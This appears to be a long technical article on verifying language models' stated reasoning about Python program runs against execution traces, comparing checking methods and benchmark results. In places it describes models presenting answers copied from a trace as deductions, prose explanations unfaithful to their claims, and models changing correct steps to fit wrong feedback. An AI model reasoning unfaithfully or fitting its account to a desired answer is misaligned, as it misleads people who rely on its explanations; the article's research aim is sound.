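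**Changes through a second name.** Two variables can refer to the same object:

```python
a = [1, 2]
b = a
b.append(3)
print(len(a))
```

The program prints 3. Line 2 gives the list a second name, `b`, instead of copying it, so adding a number through `b` also changes `a`. A recorder that logs a variable only when a statement assigns to it would still show `a` as [1, 2] at the end, and a check against that trace would confirm the false claim that `a` holds two numbers.

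A tracer that compares the printed forms of all variables after every line would log the new value of `a`. It has to save the printed form or a copy, because if it kept only a reference to the list, it would later compare the list with itself and find no change. But it wouldn't record that `a` and `b` refer to the same list. After line 2, both variables show [1, 2], just as they would if the line had been `b = a.copy()`, which makes a separate list. The false claim that `b` is a separate copy therefore agrees with every value in the trace at that point. Refuting it there would require the tracer to also record each object's identity, which Python's `id` function returns as a number.

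Variables in different functions can refer to the same list. If a function receives a list and adds to it, the caller's list changes while that function is running. A tracer that follows only the caller will record the change one line later as an effect of the call, without showing which statement made it.

**Values never assigned to a variable.** Line 4 of find_peak compares two numbers from the list without storing either, so the trace doesn't record which two it compared. A checker can still work out that they were 5 and 4, because the trace has the list and the value of mid. It can't do this for a line such as `if next(numbers) > 10`, where `next` takes the next number from a stream, because running the expression again would take a different number. The programmer would have to change the program to store the number in a variable first, then check again that the output is the same.

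## How a claimed step is compared with the trace

Even with a complete trace, a checker has to find the part that a sentence describes, and sentences rarely match trace entries one to one. In an explanation of find_peak, "the boundaries close in on position 2" describes most of the run, while "the function searches for a peak" describes no particular step.

Some researchers let the model write freely and then search the trace for entries that support what it wrote. This works on ordinary prose but produces errors. Others ask the model for one specific value or line, which can be checked against a single trace entry. This is far more reliable, but it leaves the model's prose unchecked.

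### Which claims have a counterpart in the trace

Step claims come in roughly five types. These examples are all true of the run of find_peak on [1, 3, 5, 4, 2]:

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "mid is 2 at the first comparison" | the state at step 4 |
| Change | "right drops from 4 to 2" | the states at steps 4 and 5 |
| Branch | "after the first comparison, line 6 runs" | the order of steps 4 and 5 |
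| Loop summary | "the loop runs twice and right never rises" | a calculation over steps 2 to 10 |
| Reason | "right becomes 2 because 5 is not smaller than 4" | steps 4 and 5, and the program text |

A checker can look up values, changes and branches if the recording includes them. It has to calculate the loop summary by counting how often line 3 ran and comparing each value of `right` with the previous one. That only works if the summary has a definite meaning, and many don't. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a program that merges overlapping intervals. A computer can test "the intervals should be sorted before merging" against a trace only once it is written as an assertion in code, which is either true or false of the actual list. Whoever writes the assertion also has to decide whether the intervals should be sorted by where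 they start or by where they end, which the English sentence doesn't specify.

Reasons are harder to check against the trace. The trace shows that 5 was not smaller than 4 and that `right` then became 2, but the link between the two is in the program, where line 6 runs only if the test in line 4 fails. Suppose someone claims instead that `right` becomes 2 because 5 is the largest number in the list. It is true that 5 is the largest number and that `right` becomes 2, and no trace entry contradicts the claim, but the function never looks for the largest number.

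Thakur and colleagues include an account with this kind of flaw as a sample of their verified data. The program splits a list into chunks, sorts each chunk, joins them and sorts the result. Asked which input produces [-2, -1, 0, 3], the model reasons backwards to [-2, 3, -1, 0], and its intermediate values match the trace. But the final sort destroys the original order, so all 24 orderings of these four numbers give the same output. The model presumably took its answer from the trace, which was in its prompt, and presented it as a deduction.

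### Searching the trace with a sliding window

Thakur and colleagues set out their matching algorithm in the 2026 version of their paper. It works like this:

1. Place a pointer at the first entry of the trace.
2. Have a language model extract the checkable items from the next sentence: variable names, values and control-flow words such as "else". The model only extracts these items and does not judge whether they are right.
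3. Look for each item in a window of 15 trace entries, starting from the pointer.
4. Accept the item if an entry in the window contains the cited change or value (event matching), *or* if the value is already in the program's "accumulated state" at the pointer (state consistency).
5. If an item meets neither condition, discard the account. Otherwise, move the pointer to the last entry matched and continue with the next sentence.
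6. Compare the final answer, as text, with the known input or output. Discard the account if they differ.

The window lets one sentence cover several trace entries. The pointer keeps the search moving forward, so an account has to follow the run roughly in order.

Their worked example is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by halving the range between two positions, lo and hi. If the number at the midpoint is the target, the function returns that position. If it is too small, lo moves to mid + 1, and otherwise hi moves to mid − 1. If the target isn't in the list, the function returns −1. This is the trace for the list [1, 3, 5, 7] and the target 5, in slightly different wording:

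| Entry | Content | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inputs: arr = [1, 3, 5, 7], target = 5 | 10 | arr[1] below 5? Yes |
| 2 | line that sets lo | 11 | line that raises lo |
| 3 | lo = 0 | 12 | lo = 2 |
| 4 | line that sets hi | 13 | loop test |
| 5 | hi = 3 | 14 | line that computes mid |
| 6 | loop test | 15 | mid = 2 |
| 7 | line that computes mid | 16 | arr[2] equal to 5? Yes |
| 8 | mid = 1 | 17 | return line |
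| 9 | arr[1] equal to 5? No | 18 | return value: 2 |

(The raw PySnooper output elsewhere in the paper doesn't include the results of tests, so the yes and no answers here are presumably an addition.)

The early steps of the rejected account match the trace. In the account, lo starts at 0 and hi at 3. The checker finds these values at entries 3 and 5 and moves the pointer to entry 5. Next, mid is 1 and the number at that index is below the target, so lo becomes 2. The checker matches this to entries 8, 10 and 12. In the second pass, mid is 2 and the number at that index is 5. Entries 15 and 16 confirm both values.

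The program tests for equality first, and at entry 16 that test succeeded. The account then wrongly has the else branch run and set hi to 1, on the grounds that 5 is neither greater nor smaller than 5. With the pointer at 16, the checker finds no else branch and no hi = 1 in either the window or the accumulated state. The account's final answer of −1 also fails the final comparison, since the function returned 2.

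The final comparison alone would have rejected this account, so the example shows that the step check can locate an error, but not that it catches errors an output check would miss. Thakur and colleagues report that the two checks together rejected about 30% of accounts, but not how many of those had the right final answer. Most probably did, at least among the accounts that reason from input to output, because their prompt includes the correct output and an instruction to end with it.

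Thakur and colleagues also report no error rate for the checker, so the 30% could reflect careless accounts, an overly strict checker or both. They don't estimate how many wrong accounts the checker accepted.

### Testing the window on the same run

The tests in this part are not from the paper. They apply its published rules by hand, and the released software may differ in detail. Here is an invented account of the same binary search:

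> lo starts at 0 and hi at 3. The first iteration sets mid to 2. The number there is 5, which is the target, so the function returns 2.

The account rounds incorrectly. The midpoint of 0 and 3 is 1.5, which the program rounds down to 1 and the account rounds up to 2. After the first sentence, the pointer is at entry 5. The checker then looks for mid = 2 and finds it at entry 15, in the second iteration. It finds the comparison with 5 at entry 16 and the return value at entry 18, and the final answer is correct. So the account passes, even though it describes the first iteration wrongly and leaves out the second.

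The rules cannot use the word "first". They only test whether mid becomes 2 within the next 15 entries. One pass through this loop takes seven entries, so the window covers two passes. A window of eight or nine entries would reject the false claim and still accept the true sentence about the first pass in the rejected account, but that length suits only this loop. Counting passes would be better, because the checker could then compare the claim with the first value of mid.

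**Omitted steps.** No rule requires an account to mention any particular entry, so in a short run an account can skip whole passes and still be accepted. In a longer run, skipping can get a true account rejected. For example, if an account skips three passes of seven entries each, the next value it mentions may be more than 15 entries past the pointer.

The prompt tells the model to summarise loops instead of going through each pass. For example, a function might add the numbers from 1 to 10 to a total and return whether the total is above 5. Each pass produces four trace entries: the loop line, the new number, the addition and the new total. A window that starts at the entry where the total is 0 ends during the fourth pass, and the last total it contains is 6. The checker therefore rejects the true summary "the loop leaves total at 55" and accepts the false one "the loop leaves total at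 6". The final comparison doesn't catch the error, because the function returns True for either total.

**Accumulated state** could mean the values that variables hold at the pointer or all the values they have held up to that point. Suppose the pointer is at entry 12, where lo has just become 2. If only current values count, the checker correctly rejects "lo is still 0", but it also rejects the true statement "lo started at 0". If past values count too, it accepts both. The worked example fits either reading because hi never holds the value 1. It does show that a value has to belong to the right variable, since the checker rejected hi = 1 even though mid was 1 at entry 8.

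If the language model overlooks an item during extraction, that item goes unchecked. The model might also miss a negation. From "mid never becomes 2", it might extract mid = 2. The checker would find that value at entry 15 and pass the false sentence. From "lo never becomes 3", the model might extract lo = 3, and the checker would reject a true sentence. The model might also turn "mid moves to 2, where the number is 5" into mid = 5.

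These cases show which errors can happen, but not how common they are. Researchers could measure that by changing one value or branch in accounts known to be correct and counting how many altered accounts the checker accepts. They could also run the checker on the unaltered accounts to see how often it rejects correct ones.

### Asking for one answer at one point

The tester can avoid the mismatch between sentences and entries by choosing which step the model has to describe. Tang and colleagues do this with *probe questions*, whose answers come from the trace. Whenever a statement changes a variable, their software creates a question about the variable's new value and type. It also creates a question about which line runs next after a branch or loop test, and whenever the run jumps back to an earlier line. The find_peak run yields 13 questions, six about values and seven about next lines.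 The researchers use at most ten per program, and the average is 7.8.

Each question specifies which execution of the line it refers to. For the binary search, one question would be about the value and type of mid after the midpoint line runs for the first time, and the answer is "1; int". A model that rounds up would answer 2, which is wrong even if mid is 2 after later executions.

Questions about the next line have two weaknesses. After a simple if-else test, only two lines can come next, so a guess is right about half the time. The model also has to answer with the exact text of the line, without its number, so if both branches start with `count = count + 1`, the answer is the same whichever branch the model predicts.

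Wang and colleagues instead ask the model to predict the output of print statements at fixed points in the program, writing some reasoning before each prediction. The predictions come in the same order as the prints, so the software can compare each one with the real output without searching for a match. In one of their examples, the model gets three of six printed values wrong, including the return value, but still gives the correct final answer.

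The software does not grade the reasoning before each prediction. One example that Wang and colleagues label as fully accurate contains a mistake in that reasoning. A line of the program applies Python's `title()` method to a text that starts with "L6r7gxk". The model correctly predicts "L6R7Gxk" and earns full marks, but it explains that the method capitalises the first character of each alphanumeric segment. "L6r7gxk" is a single segment, so that rule would leave the r and the g in lower case. Python also capitalises a letter that follows a digit.

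Chen and colleagues ask for several variables at once, at a declared checkpoint. In the program that reads 1,002 characters, the model has to give this state just before pass 502:

```
{"ans": 63250, "cnt1": 500, "dp1": 500}
```

All three values have to be right. The grader compares the values themselves, so differences in spacing don't matter. In a second task, the model must give the values of the same variables right after the loop. At least one of the main variables must differ between the two checkpoints, so a model can't get both right by repeating one answer. The researchers also ran each program repeatedly to confirm that the checkpoint was reachable and the state was the same every time.

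The state at pass 502 is hard to guess, but a model can get it right without following the 501 passes before it. The input is "01" repeated 501 times, so cnt1 follows a simple pattern. After an odd number of passes n, it is n − 1, and after an even number it is 2. A model that notices this can calculate the state directly. That is good reasoning, but the check can't distinguish it from following the run. In effect, it is a final-output check at an earlier point in the program. If the answer is wrong, the grader also can't tell which pass the model got wrong.

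### Turning prose into executable claims

In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) try to let a model reason in free form while software checks much of its reasoning. They use "trace" to mean the model's written reasoning, not the record of a program run. They tested their system on competition mathematics, robot route planning and working out family relationships from stories.

The system uses a language model to prepare the reasoning for checking. In one step, the model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. It doesn't see the reasoning at this point, because it might otherwise leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. In the next step, the model translates the reasoning into four kinds of statement:

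- **COMPUTE** assigns the result of a calculation to a variable, such as x = 2 × 15.
- **ASSUME** takes a premise from the problem.
- **DEDUCE** draws a conclusion, if possible by a named rule. One rule is that if x equals y and y equals z, then x equals z.
- **CONCLUDE** gives the final answer.

Software can then run every calculation and compare the result with the value in the reasoning. It also checks that each step relies only on facts from the problem or on earlier steps. If a constraint, such as a rule that the robot must not enter a certain square, is in executable form, the software tests it after every step. When a check fails, the system returns the location of the error and prompts the model to revise its reasoning, up to five times.

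A language model judges everything else: whether each deduction follows, whether each assumption fits the problem, whether the reasoning satisfies constraints stated only in words, and whether the conclusion follows from the steps. The mechanical checks also depend on a model, because it wrote the list of facts and the translation. If the model corrects a mistake while translating, the software checks a calculation that wasn't in the original reasoning. Under the translation prompt, the model must also add any assumptions that the reasoning introduces, so a false assumption can still get into the list.

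Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate how faithful the translation was in 400 planning problems. The average was 7.72 out of 10 where the system's verdict was correct and 7.55 where it was wrong. They take this as evidence that better translations lead to better verdicts, but the difference is small and the ratings come from another model.

How much the software can check depends on the subject. It handled 80.7% of the step checks in competition mathematics and 62% to 71% in route planning, but only 2.8% in the family stories. It handled fewer of the constraint checks: 10.8% in mathematics, 36% to 43% in planning and 0.8% in the stories. Replacing the mechanical checks with a model's judgment lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons, which suggests that mechanical checks are useful where they apply.

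Unlike Thakur and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues measured how often their checker is wrong. On a set of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. If the reasoning has a 0.6 probability of being right, as in the earlier example, acceptance by this checker would raise that to 0.93. The error rates may well be higher for subjects like the family stories, where a model makes nearly all the judgments.

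VeryTrace calculates each step from the values in the reasoning itself, and it also isn't designed to check an account against a program run. The earlier account of find_peak that starts `right` at 5 would probably pass the arithmetic checks, because its calculations are correct for the values it uses. To catch the error, the software would have to test the translated claim `right == 5`, like an assertion, against the recorded state after line 1, where it is false.

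### What the stricter checks leave unread

The sliding window and VeryTrace both check whatever claims the model makes. This makes them useful for reasoning that already exists, but a model can avoid errors by being vague. An account such as "the search narrows and the function returns 2" gives the checker almost nothing to reject. With probe questions, print points and checkpoints, the tester chooses what the model must state, so the model can't skip a step it would get wrong. The comparison is also far more certain, since the trace contains a definite answer. However, these methods only test whether the model can state facts about the run, and its explanation can be wrong even if all of those facts are right.

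*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports an extreme case of this. The researchers trained small, outdated GPT-2 models to produce both structured claims about a piece of code and a prose explanation. In one example, the structured claims about running time, memory use and correctness all matched the checker's results, but the prose described an unrelated algorithm. Across the examples they reviewed, the prose gave the correct running time in only about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three options. The training rewarded correct claims but never rewarded prose for agreeing with them.

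Current models write far better explanations, so the gap is probably much smaller for them. But a checker that reads only the structured claims would miss it whatever its size. Asking a model to attach a line number, a pass number and a value to each sentence would make those details easy to check against the trace, though someone would still have to check that the sentence means the same thing as the details.

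## What step checks have found about language models

Researchers have put questions about single steps to dozens of models, usually alongside questions about the final output. An early benchmark of this kind is REval, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, built from two collections of Python programs. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the checkpoint questions.) They recorded test runs of the programs and turned the recordings into 3,152 problems. Each problem gives an input and picks out one line, and the model has to answer four questions:

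1. Does this line run?
2. What are the value and type of a certain variable after it?
3. Which line runs next?
4. What is the output?

The 15 models tested were right 61.0% of the time about whether the line runs, 35.6% about the variable, 19.4% about the next line and 61.8% about the output. The average over all four was 44.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 75.0%. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024.

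The tasks are hard to compare, although outputs look easier than steps here. Random guessing would score 50% on whether a line runs. Usually only one or two lines can run next, so a model that named any possible successor should score far above 19.4% on predicting the next line. Seven of the models scored below 10%, probably more because they had trouble with the question itself than because they had trouble tracing the program.

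REval also has a consistency score for how well the four answers fit together. The researchers reason that each question requires the knowledge needed for the one before, so a model shouldn't get a later question right after missing an earlier one. For each problem, the model earns

- 1 point if all four answers are right,
- 1/2 if only the output is wrong,
- 1/4 if the first two answers are right and the last two wrong,
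- 1/8 if only the first answer is right,
- 0 for any other pattern.

The score is the average over all problems, multiplied by 100. The models averaged 10.3, and GPT-4 Turbo got 42.5.

The average score of 10.3 mostly reflects low accuracy rather than self-contradiction. Four wrong answers earn 0, even though they are perfectly consistent by the researchers' own rule. If GPT-4 Turbo's four answers had been right or wrong independently of one another, its accuracies would have produced a score of about 35. The base version of CodeLlama-7B, one of the weakest models, scored 4.0, exactly what the same calculation gives.

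The assumed order of difficulty doesn't always hold either. In find_peak, line 4 follows line 3 whatever value mid has, so a model can get mid wrong and the next line right without contradicting itself, but it still scores 0.

### Right outputs and wrong states

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight stronger models on 60 programming problems. Each problem has an average of 4.3 implementations, which are different programs that solve it, and the model has to predict their outputs on about eight inputs. Language models wrote all 255 implementations, and every one passes its problem's tests.

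For the intermediate states, the researchers recorded program runs and had five language models pick error-prone steps from the traces and write questions about them. Human experts then checked the questions. One sample function goes through a list, multiplies each number after the first by a factor, adds the number before it and keeps the last digit. The question is what value the function stores at position 1 for the list [1, 5, 9] and the factor 2. The answer is 1, because 5 × 2 + 1 = 11.

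Three scores summarise a model's performance on a problem:

- I = 1 if the model predicts every output of every implementation correctly, and 0 otherwise
- W = number of state questions answered correctly / number of state questions
- RCS = I × W

RCS stands for reasoning consistency score. A model that gets all the outputs and three of four state questions right scores 0.75. If it gets any of the thirty or so outputs wrong, it scores 0.

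The researchers used several prompts. These are the average percentages for five of the models, when answering directly and when told to reason in writing first:

| Model | Outputs (I), direct | States (W), direct | Outputs (I), with reasoning | States (W), with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.62 | 18.96 | 87.91 | 64.93 |
| o3 | 83.52 | 9.73 | 82.42 | 67.60 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.93 | 62.40 | 68.13 | 64.23 |
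| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.04 | 67.95 | 64.84 | 64.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.76 | 27.73 | 51.65 | 64.74 |

(The output scores are all multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit the 60 problems that the paper describes.)

Gao and colleagues call the combination of correct outputs and wrong states "superficial execution" and attribute it to shortcuts. Their main example is GPT-5 when it answers directly. It got at least one state question wrong on every problem, and its RCS was only 15.93.

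But Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 show no such gap when answering directly. Written reasoning raised GPT-5's state score by 46 points and its output score by only 3, so GPT-5 could evidently find many of these states when prompted to work them out. Without written reasoning, the older Claude 3.7 scored 61.90 on states and o3 scored 9.73, although o3 was much better at outputs. The gap looks more like a quirk in how some models respond when asked for only an answer than a limit on what they can trace.

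The two columns also count success differently. The output score is all-or-nothing for each problem, while the state score gives partial credit. GPT-5's gap is more striking as a result, because it did worse on the more lenient score. For Claude 4.5, the difference in scoring hides a gap: counted by implementation instead of by problem, it got 89.75% of outputs right, well above its state score of 62.40. Even these figures aren't directly comparable, because the question writers looked for steps where a model was likely to make a mistake.

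With written reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63 and 68 on states, although their output scores ranged from 34 to 88. Models of such different ability probably didn't reach a similar level by chance. Perhaps a third of the questions are very hard, or some are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. Checking whether the models missed the same questions would help test these explanations.

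GPT-5 gave the right output for 95.44% of the implementations, but it was right on every implementation for only 84.62% of problems. Gao and colleagues see this drop as a sign that models depend on how a program is written, but random errors would be enough to explain it. With an average of 4.3 implementations per problem, a model that is right 95.44% of the time would get all of them right on about 82% of problems. Their better evidence is that models generally did best on code written by models from their own family.

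### Finding a state is different from having used it

Suppose a model correctly predicts that find_peak returns 2 for [1, 3, 5, 4, 2]. In a new session, someone asks for the value of mid after line 3 has run for the second time, and the model answers 2 instead of 1. This shows that the model failed to find that state when asked, but not that it used the wrong value when it predicted the output. It may have predicted the output by spotting the 5 in the list, without tracing anything. Or it may have traced the run correctly the first time and then miscounted the passes in the new session, since it didn't need to count them to predict the output.

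The main objection to treating results like CoRE's as evidence of how a model reached its output is that the state questions are asked separately. In the task Gao and colleagues define, the model receives the program, the input and the state question, but not its earlier reasoning about the output. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the state to reach its output, since it may have worked out the state only when asked.

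Some mismatches will also arise by chance. If a model gets 90% of outputs and 90% of states right, and its errors are independent, it will pair a right output with a wrong state 9% of the time without taking any shortcuts. GPT-5's 18.96 is much too low to be explained by chance. The model clearly didn't work out most of those states when asked for them directly, but how it predicted the outputs is still unknown.

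A test of the original reasoning would need the model to write the states before the output, in the same response. Nye and colleagues' model did this in 2021, writing a trace and then an answer. A checker can then tell whether the steps the model wrote were right.

Testing faithfulness, meaning whether the output depended on those steps, requires an intervention. A researcher could change one written value, let the model continue from there and see whether the output changes as it should. The change has to be one that would still affect the program's output after its later steps run.

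Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also look for the program's state there. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) does this for 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It uses short Python programs and keeps the prompt format and the possible answers fixed, so that the researchers can compare each model's internal activity across layers and intervene in it.

One observation in CoRE suggests that models sometimes fit their written steps to the answer. In one method that Gao and colleagues tried, the model revises its work after feedback on its output. When the feedback wrongly rejected a correct output, models readily changed intermediate steps that had been right.

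The objection matters less to someone who only needs the program's state. A programmer who asks a model what a variable holds at line 40 wants the correct value, regardless of how the model would predict the final output.

### Reading the reasoning behind wrong outputs

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of separate sessions in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* by reading the reasoning that came with each prediction. They gave each of 427 Python programs five ordinary inputs, five edge cases, such as empty or very long inputs, and two invalid inputs that should cause an error. Four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) had to write out their reasoning and predict the outcome. The predictions were right about 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

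For each wrong prediction, three of the researchers independently marked where the reasoning first departed from the run and why. They arrived at nine kinds of error. Adding up their counts for ordinary and edge-case inputs gives 1,400 failures:

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | works out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 |
| Indexing | 127 | has a loop count from −11 up to −1 when it never runs |
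| Misreported output | 116 | reaches "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | leaves out updates inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts or logic | 99 | treats 2639 as prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 97 | gets the length of a text wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | judges two different characters to be equal and takes the wrong branch |
| Misjudged built-in function | 55 | misapplies Python's `split()` |
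| Hallucination | 34 | claims that a slow program will time out |

Almost half of the failures were computation errors. More than half occurred at basic statements such as assignments and arithmetic, rather than at loops or conditionals. Comparing the model's steps with the trace would catch most of these errors where they happen, if the model writes the value down.

Misreported outputs make up 8% of the failures. In these cases, the model got the steps right but miscopied the final output, so its account could pass a step check and fail the final-output check, which is the reverse of coincidental correctness.

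The researchers read only the reasoning behind failures, so they can't tell how often the models reached right outputs through wrong steps. The four models made 20,496 predictions, of which about 18,800 were right. If even one in twenty of those right predictions contained a faulty step, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be more than 900 hidden errors in addition to the roughly 1,700 visible failures. Finding the real rate would require checking a sample of the right predictions against their traces.

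Abdollahi and colleagues also tried an intervention similar to the one described above. For each of 439 computation errors, they wrote and ran a short Python expression for the calculation the model had got wrong. They then gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the right value, and had it finish. The number of wrong outputs fell by 59%, to 181.

This is some evidence that the outputs depended on the faulty calculations. But a model may succeed on a second try without the corrected value, so a fair test would also need control cases where the model continued from the same point without it. When the output stayed wrong, the model sometimes failed to use the corrected value or made a new mistake later.

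### Newer models and longer runs

The checkpoint benchmark from October 2026 covers more recent models. Chen and colleagues built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. In each case, the model has to predict four things: the program's output on an input that gives a short run, its output on an input that gives a longer one, its state at a point inside a loop of the longer run, and its state right after that loop. The models could not run code or use other tools.

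The researchers tested four models, three of them both with a high level of reasoning and with reasoning switched off or, for GPT-5.6 Sol, set to the minimum. Here is the share of completed answers that were right, in percent:

| Model and reasoning level | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
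| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With high reasoning, all four models score between 82% and 93% on short-run outputs. After the loop, GPT-5.6 Sol gets 63.5% of the states right, while Qwen3.8 gets 14.5%. Someone who tested only short-run outputs would badly underestimate how much these models differ.

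The two output tasks give the clearest comparison because they use the same program and change only the input. Among 2,397 such pairs in Python, a model was right on the short run and wrong on the long one 528 times, and the reverse happened 147 times. With high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26, so most of the reversals came from models answering with little or no reasoning. Presumably some of the long runs had outputs that were easier to guess.

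Chen and colleagues warn that their results don't isolate whether models lose track as a run gets longer, because a longer input can also send the program down other branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. After adjusting for the task, the model, the measured length of the run and other factors, they found no evidence that a higher cumulative state load brought additional errors. They caution that their measures of run length and state size rise and fall together, so the separate effects are hard to estimate.

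Unlike the output tasks, the state tasks insert a checkpoint into the program and usually require the model to report several variables in a fixed format. In the program that reads 1,002 characters, the output is the final value of ans, but the state after the loop also includes cnt1 and dp1. If a model got each of three values right 87% of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 66% of the time. Having to report several values could by itself produce a gap of the size seen for GPT-5.6 Sol.

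Formatting may also have contributed. About 11% of all responses broke the requested answer format, and the share was about a quarter for Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3 with high reasoning. The graders still accepted these answers when they could identify a correct result. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model had reasoned wrongly, miscopied a value or run out of space.

Each task ran in a fresh session, so the scores don't show whether a model used the state to get the output. Chen and colleagues also kept only one response per task, so it's unclear how many of the errors a second attempt would have avoided. Stronger models have come out since, and the percentages will become outdated sooner than these questions about how to interpret them.

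### Code from real projects

Most of the programs in these benchmarks are contest solutions or short exercises. The checkpoint benchmark also includes one routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python network library, run on 30 inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning solved 6 of the routine's 120 tasks and none of the 60 that required a program state as the answer. The other six settings solved none of the 120. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the drop from 93% on short contest runs is large.

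In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, RE2-Bench, from problems in older collections and functions in real Python projects. They sorted the problems into lower and higher complexity using nine measures, including how deeply loops and conditionals are nested and how many outside libraries the code calls. None of the problems from the older collections, which include CRUXEval, was in the higher group.

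The researchers tested five models on 500 problems, each model with more reasoning and with less. The average share of correct outputs fell from 72.3% on lower-complexity problems to 36.1% on higher-complexity ones. The researchers also asked about steps on 200 of the problems. The share with every loop value right fell from 41.1% to 20.2%, and the share with every branch right fell from 71.5% to 22.9%.

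Complex programs contain more branches, so a score that requires every branch prediction to be right falls even if the model predicts each branch equally well. With partial credit for individual branches, the average still fell from 75.7% to 48.8%. The model only has to predict whether the program takes each branch, so random guessing would do about as well as the lower score.

The data that real code handles is part of the difficulty. An output may be an object with many fields, and Liu and colleagues gave the models its empty structure to fill in. Without that structure, the five models with more reasoning averaged 23.6% on complex outputs, down from 39.0%. Some apparent failures to trace the program may therefore be failures to write the answer in the right structure.

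The researchers also read 400 pieces of reasoning behind wrong predictions and sorted the failures into 18 kinds. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 counted the passes of a loop correctly but started its counter at the wrong value. The mistake carried over into later values and led the model to predict that the program would stop with an error. In another, Gemini 3 Pro treated "nan", Python's marker for a result that is not a number, as an ordinary finite value and so took the wrong branch. An early version of CWM, a model trained on execution traces, followed the right branch but returned the number 0 instead of the text "0", a mistake that can be caught by checking types as well as values.

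Findings differ on whether complicated code causes more errors. Liu and colleagues found that models succeeded less often on programs with more branches. Chen and colleagues found no consistent link with a similar measure, and in Abdollahi and colleagues' study, the programs that caused failures had fewer branches on average than those that didn't. One likely reason is that simple code can take many steps to run. An input can make a two-line loop repeat a thousand times, and Abdollahi and colleagues' edge cases included inputs of that kind.

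A model might also trace one run correctly without understanding what would change it. Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues tested this in *The Path Not Taken* (2026) with 445 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model must predict which lines run on a given input, then change the input so that the program reaches a branch that the original input did not reach. On the hardest group of programs, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the lines correctly in 59.6% of cases, found a suitable input in 91.5% and did both in 55.3%.

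If success on the two tasks were unrelated, the model would have managed both in 54.5% of cases, almost exactly the observed share. For GPT-5 mini, the observed share was 29.8% and the expected share was 30.0%. So within that group of programs, a model that predicted the path correctly was about as likely to redirect it as one that didn't. Path prediction is the stricter task because the list of lines has to match exactly, while any input that reaches the branch counts as a successful redirection.

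Agents that work on running software must also track the state that a program keeps from one request to the next. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) gave four models the code of a small service, a record of earlier requests and responses, and a change to the code or the stored data. The models had to predict the responses to 40 further requests. When they could see the correct response to each earlier request, they scored 54.3% to 61.7% on the responses that the change affected. Their errors compounded when they had to rely on their own earlier predictions instead.

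## Whether training on checked steps changes what models learn

If training rewards only correct outputs, a response with wrong intermediate values and the right answer gets the same reward as one with no errors. The gap between models' accuracy on outputs and on program states might therefore come partly from training. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same programs, rewarding one only for correct outputs and the other for correct steps too, and comparing the results.

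Developers can use traces in training in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example texts, such as explanations of program runs, and developers can use traces to write or filter these examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Part of that score can come from the trace.

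### Adding steps to the reward

Tang and colleagues made this comparison with their training method, ExecVerify. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, and used a larger model to write short Python programs as training data. They kept only examples whose output the 7B model predicted correctly in at most three of ten attempts.

During training, the model predicts the output and answers the probe questions in the same response. Its reward is

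R = 2 × ((1 − α) × O + α × W),

where O is 1 if the output is right and 0 otherwise, W is the share of probe questions answered correctly, and α is the weight given to the steps. With α = 0.5, a response with the right output and 6 of 10 probe questions right earns 2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.6 out of 2. A right output with every probe question wrong earns 1, and so does a wrong output with every probe question right. The exact weight hardly matters: the trained model's average score stayed between 80.6 and 80.8 when the researchers tried α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

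The training algorithm samples eight responses to each problem and favours those that earn more than the group's average. If all eight have the right output, rewards based only on output are identical, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With step rewards, a response with nine probe questions right earns 1.9 and one with six right earns 1.6, so training still favours the more accurate one.

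Some versions of the model first had a warm-up, in which they learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers used only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. These are the scores, in percent, on the four kinds of REval question:

| Training | Does the line run? | Variable | Next line | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Output rewards | 83.2 | 65.1 | 50.4 | 77.3 |
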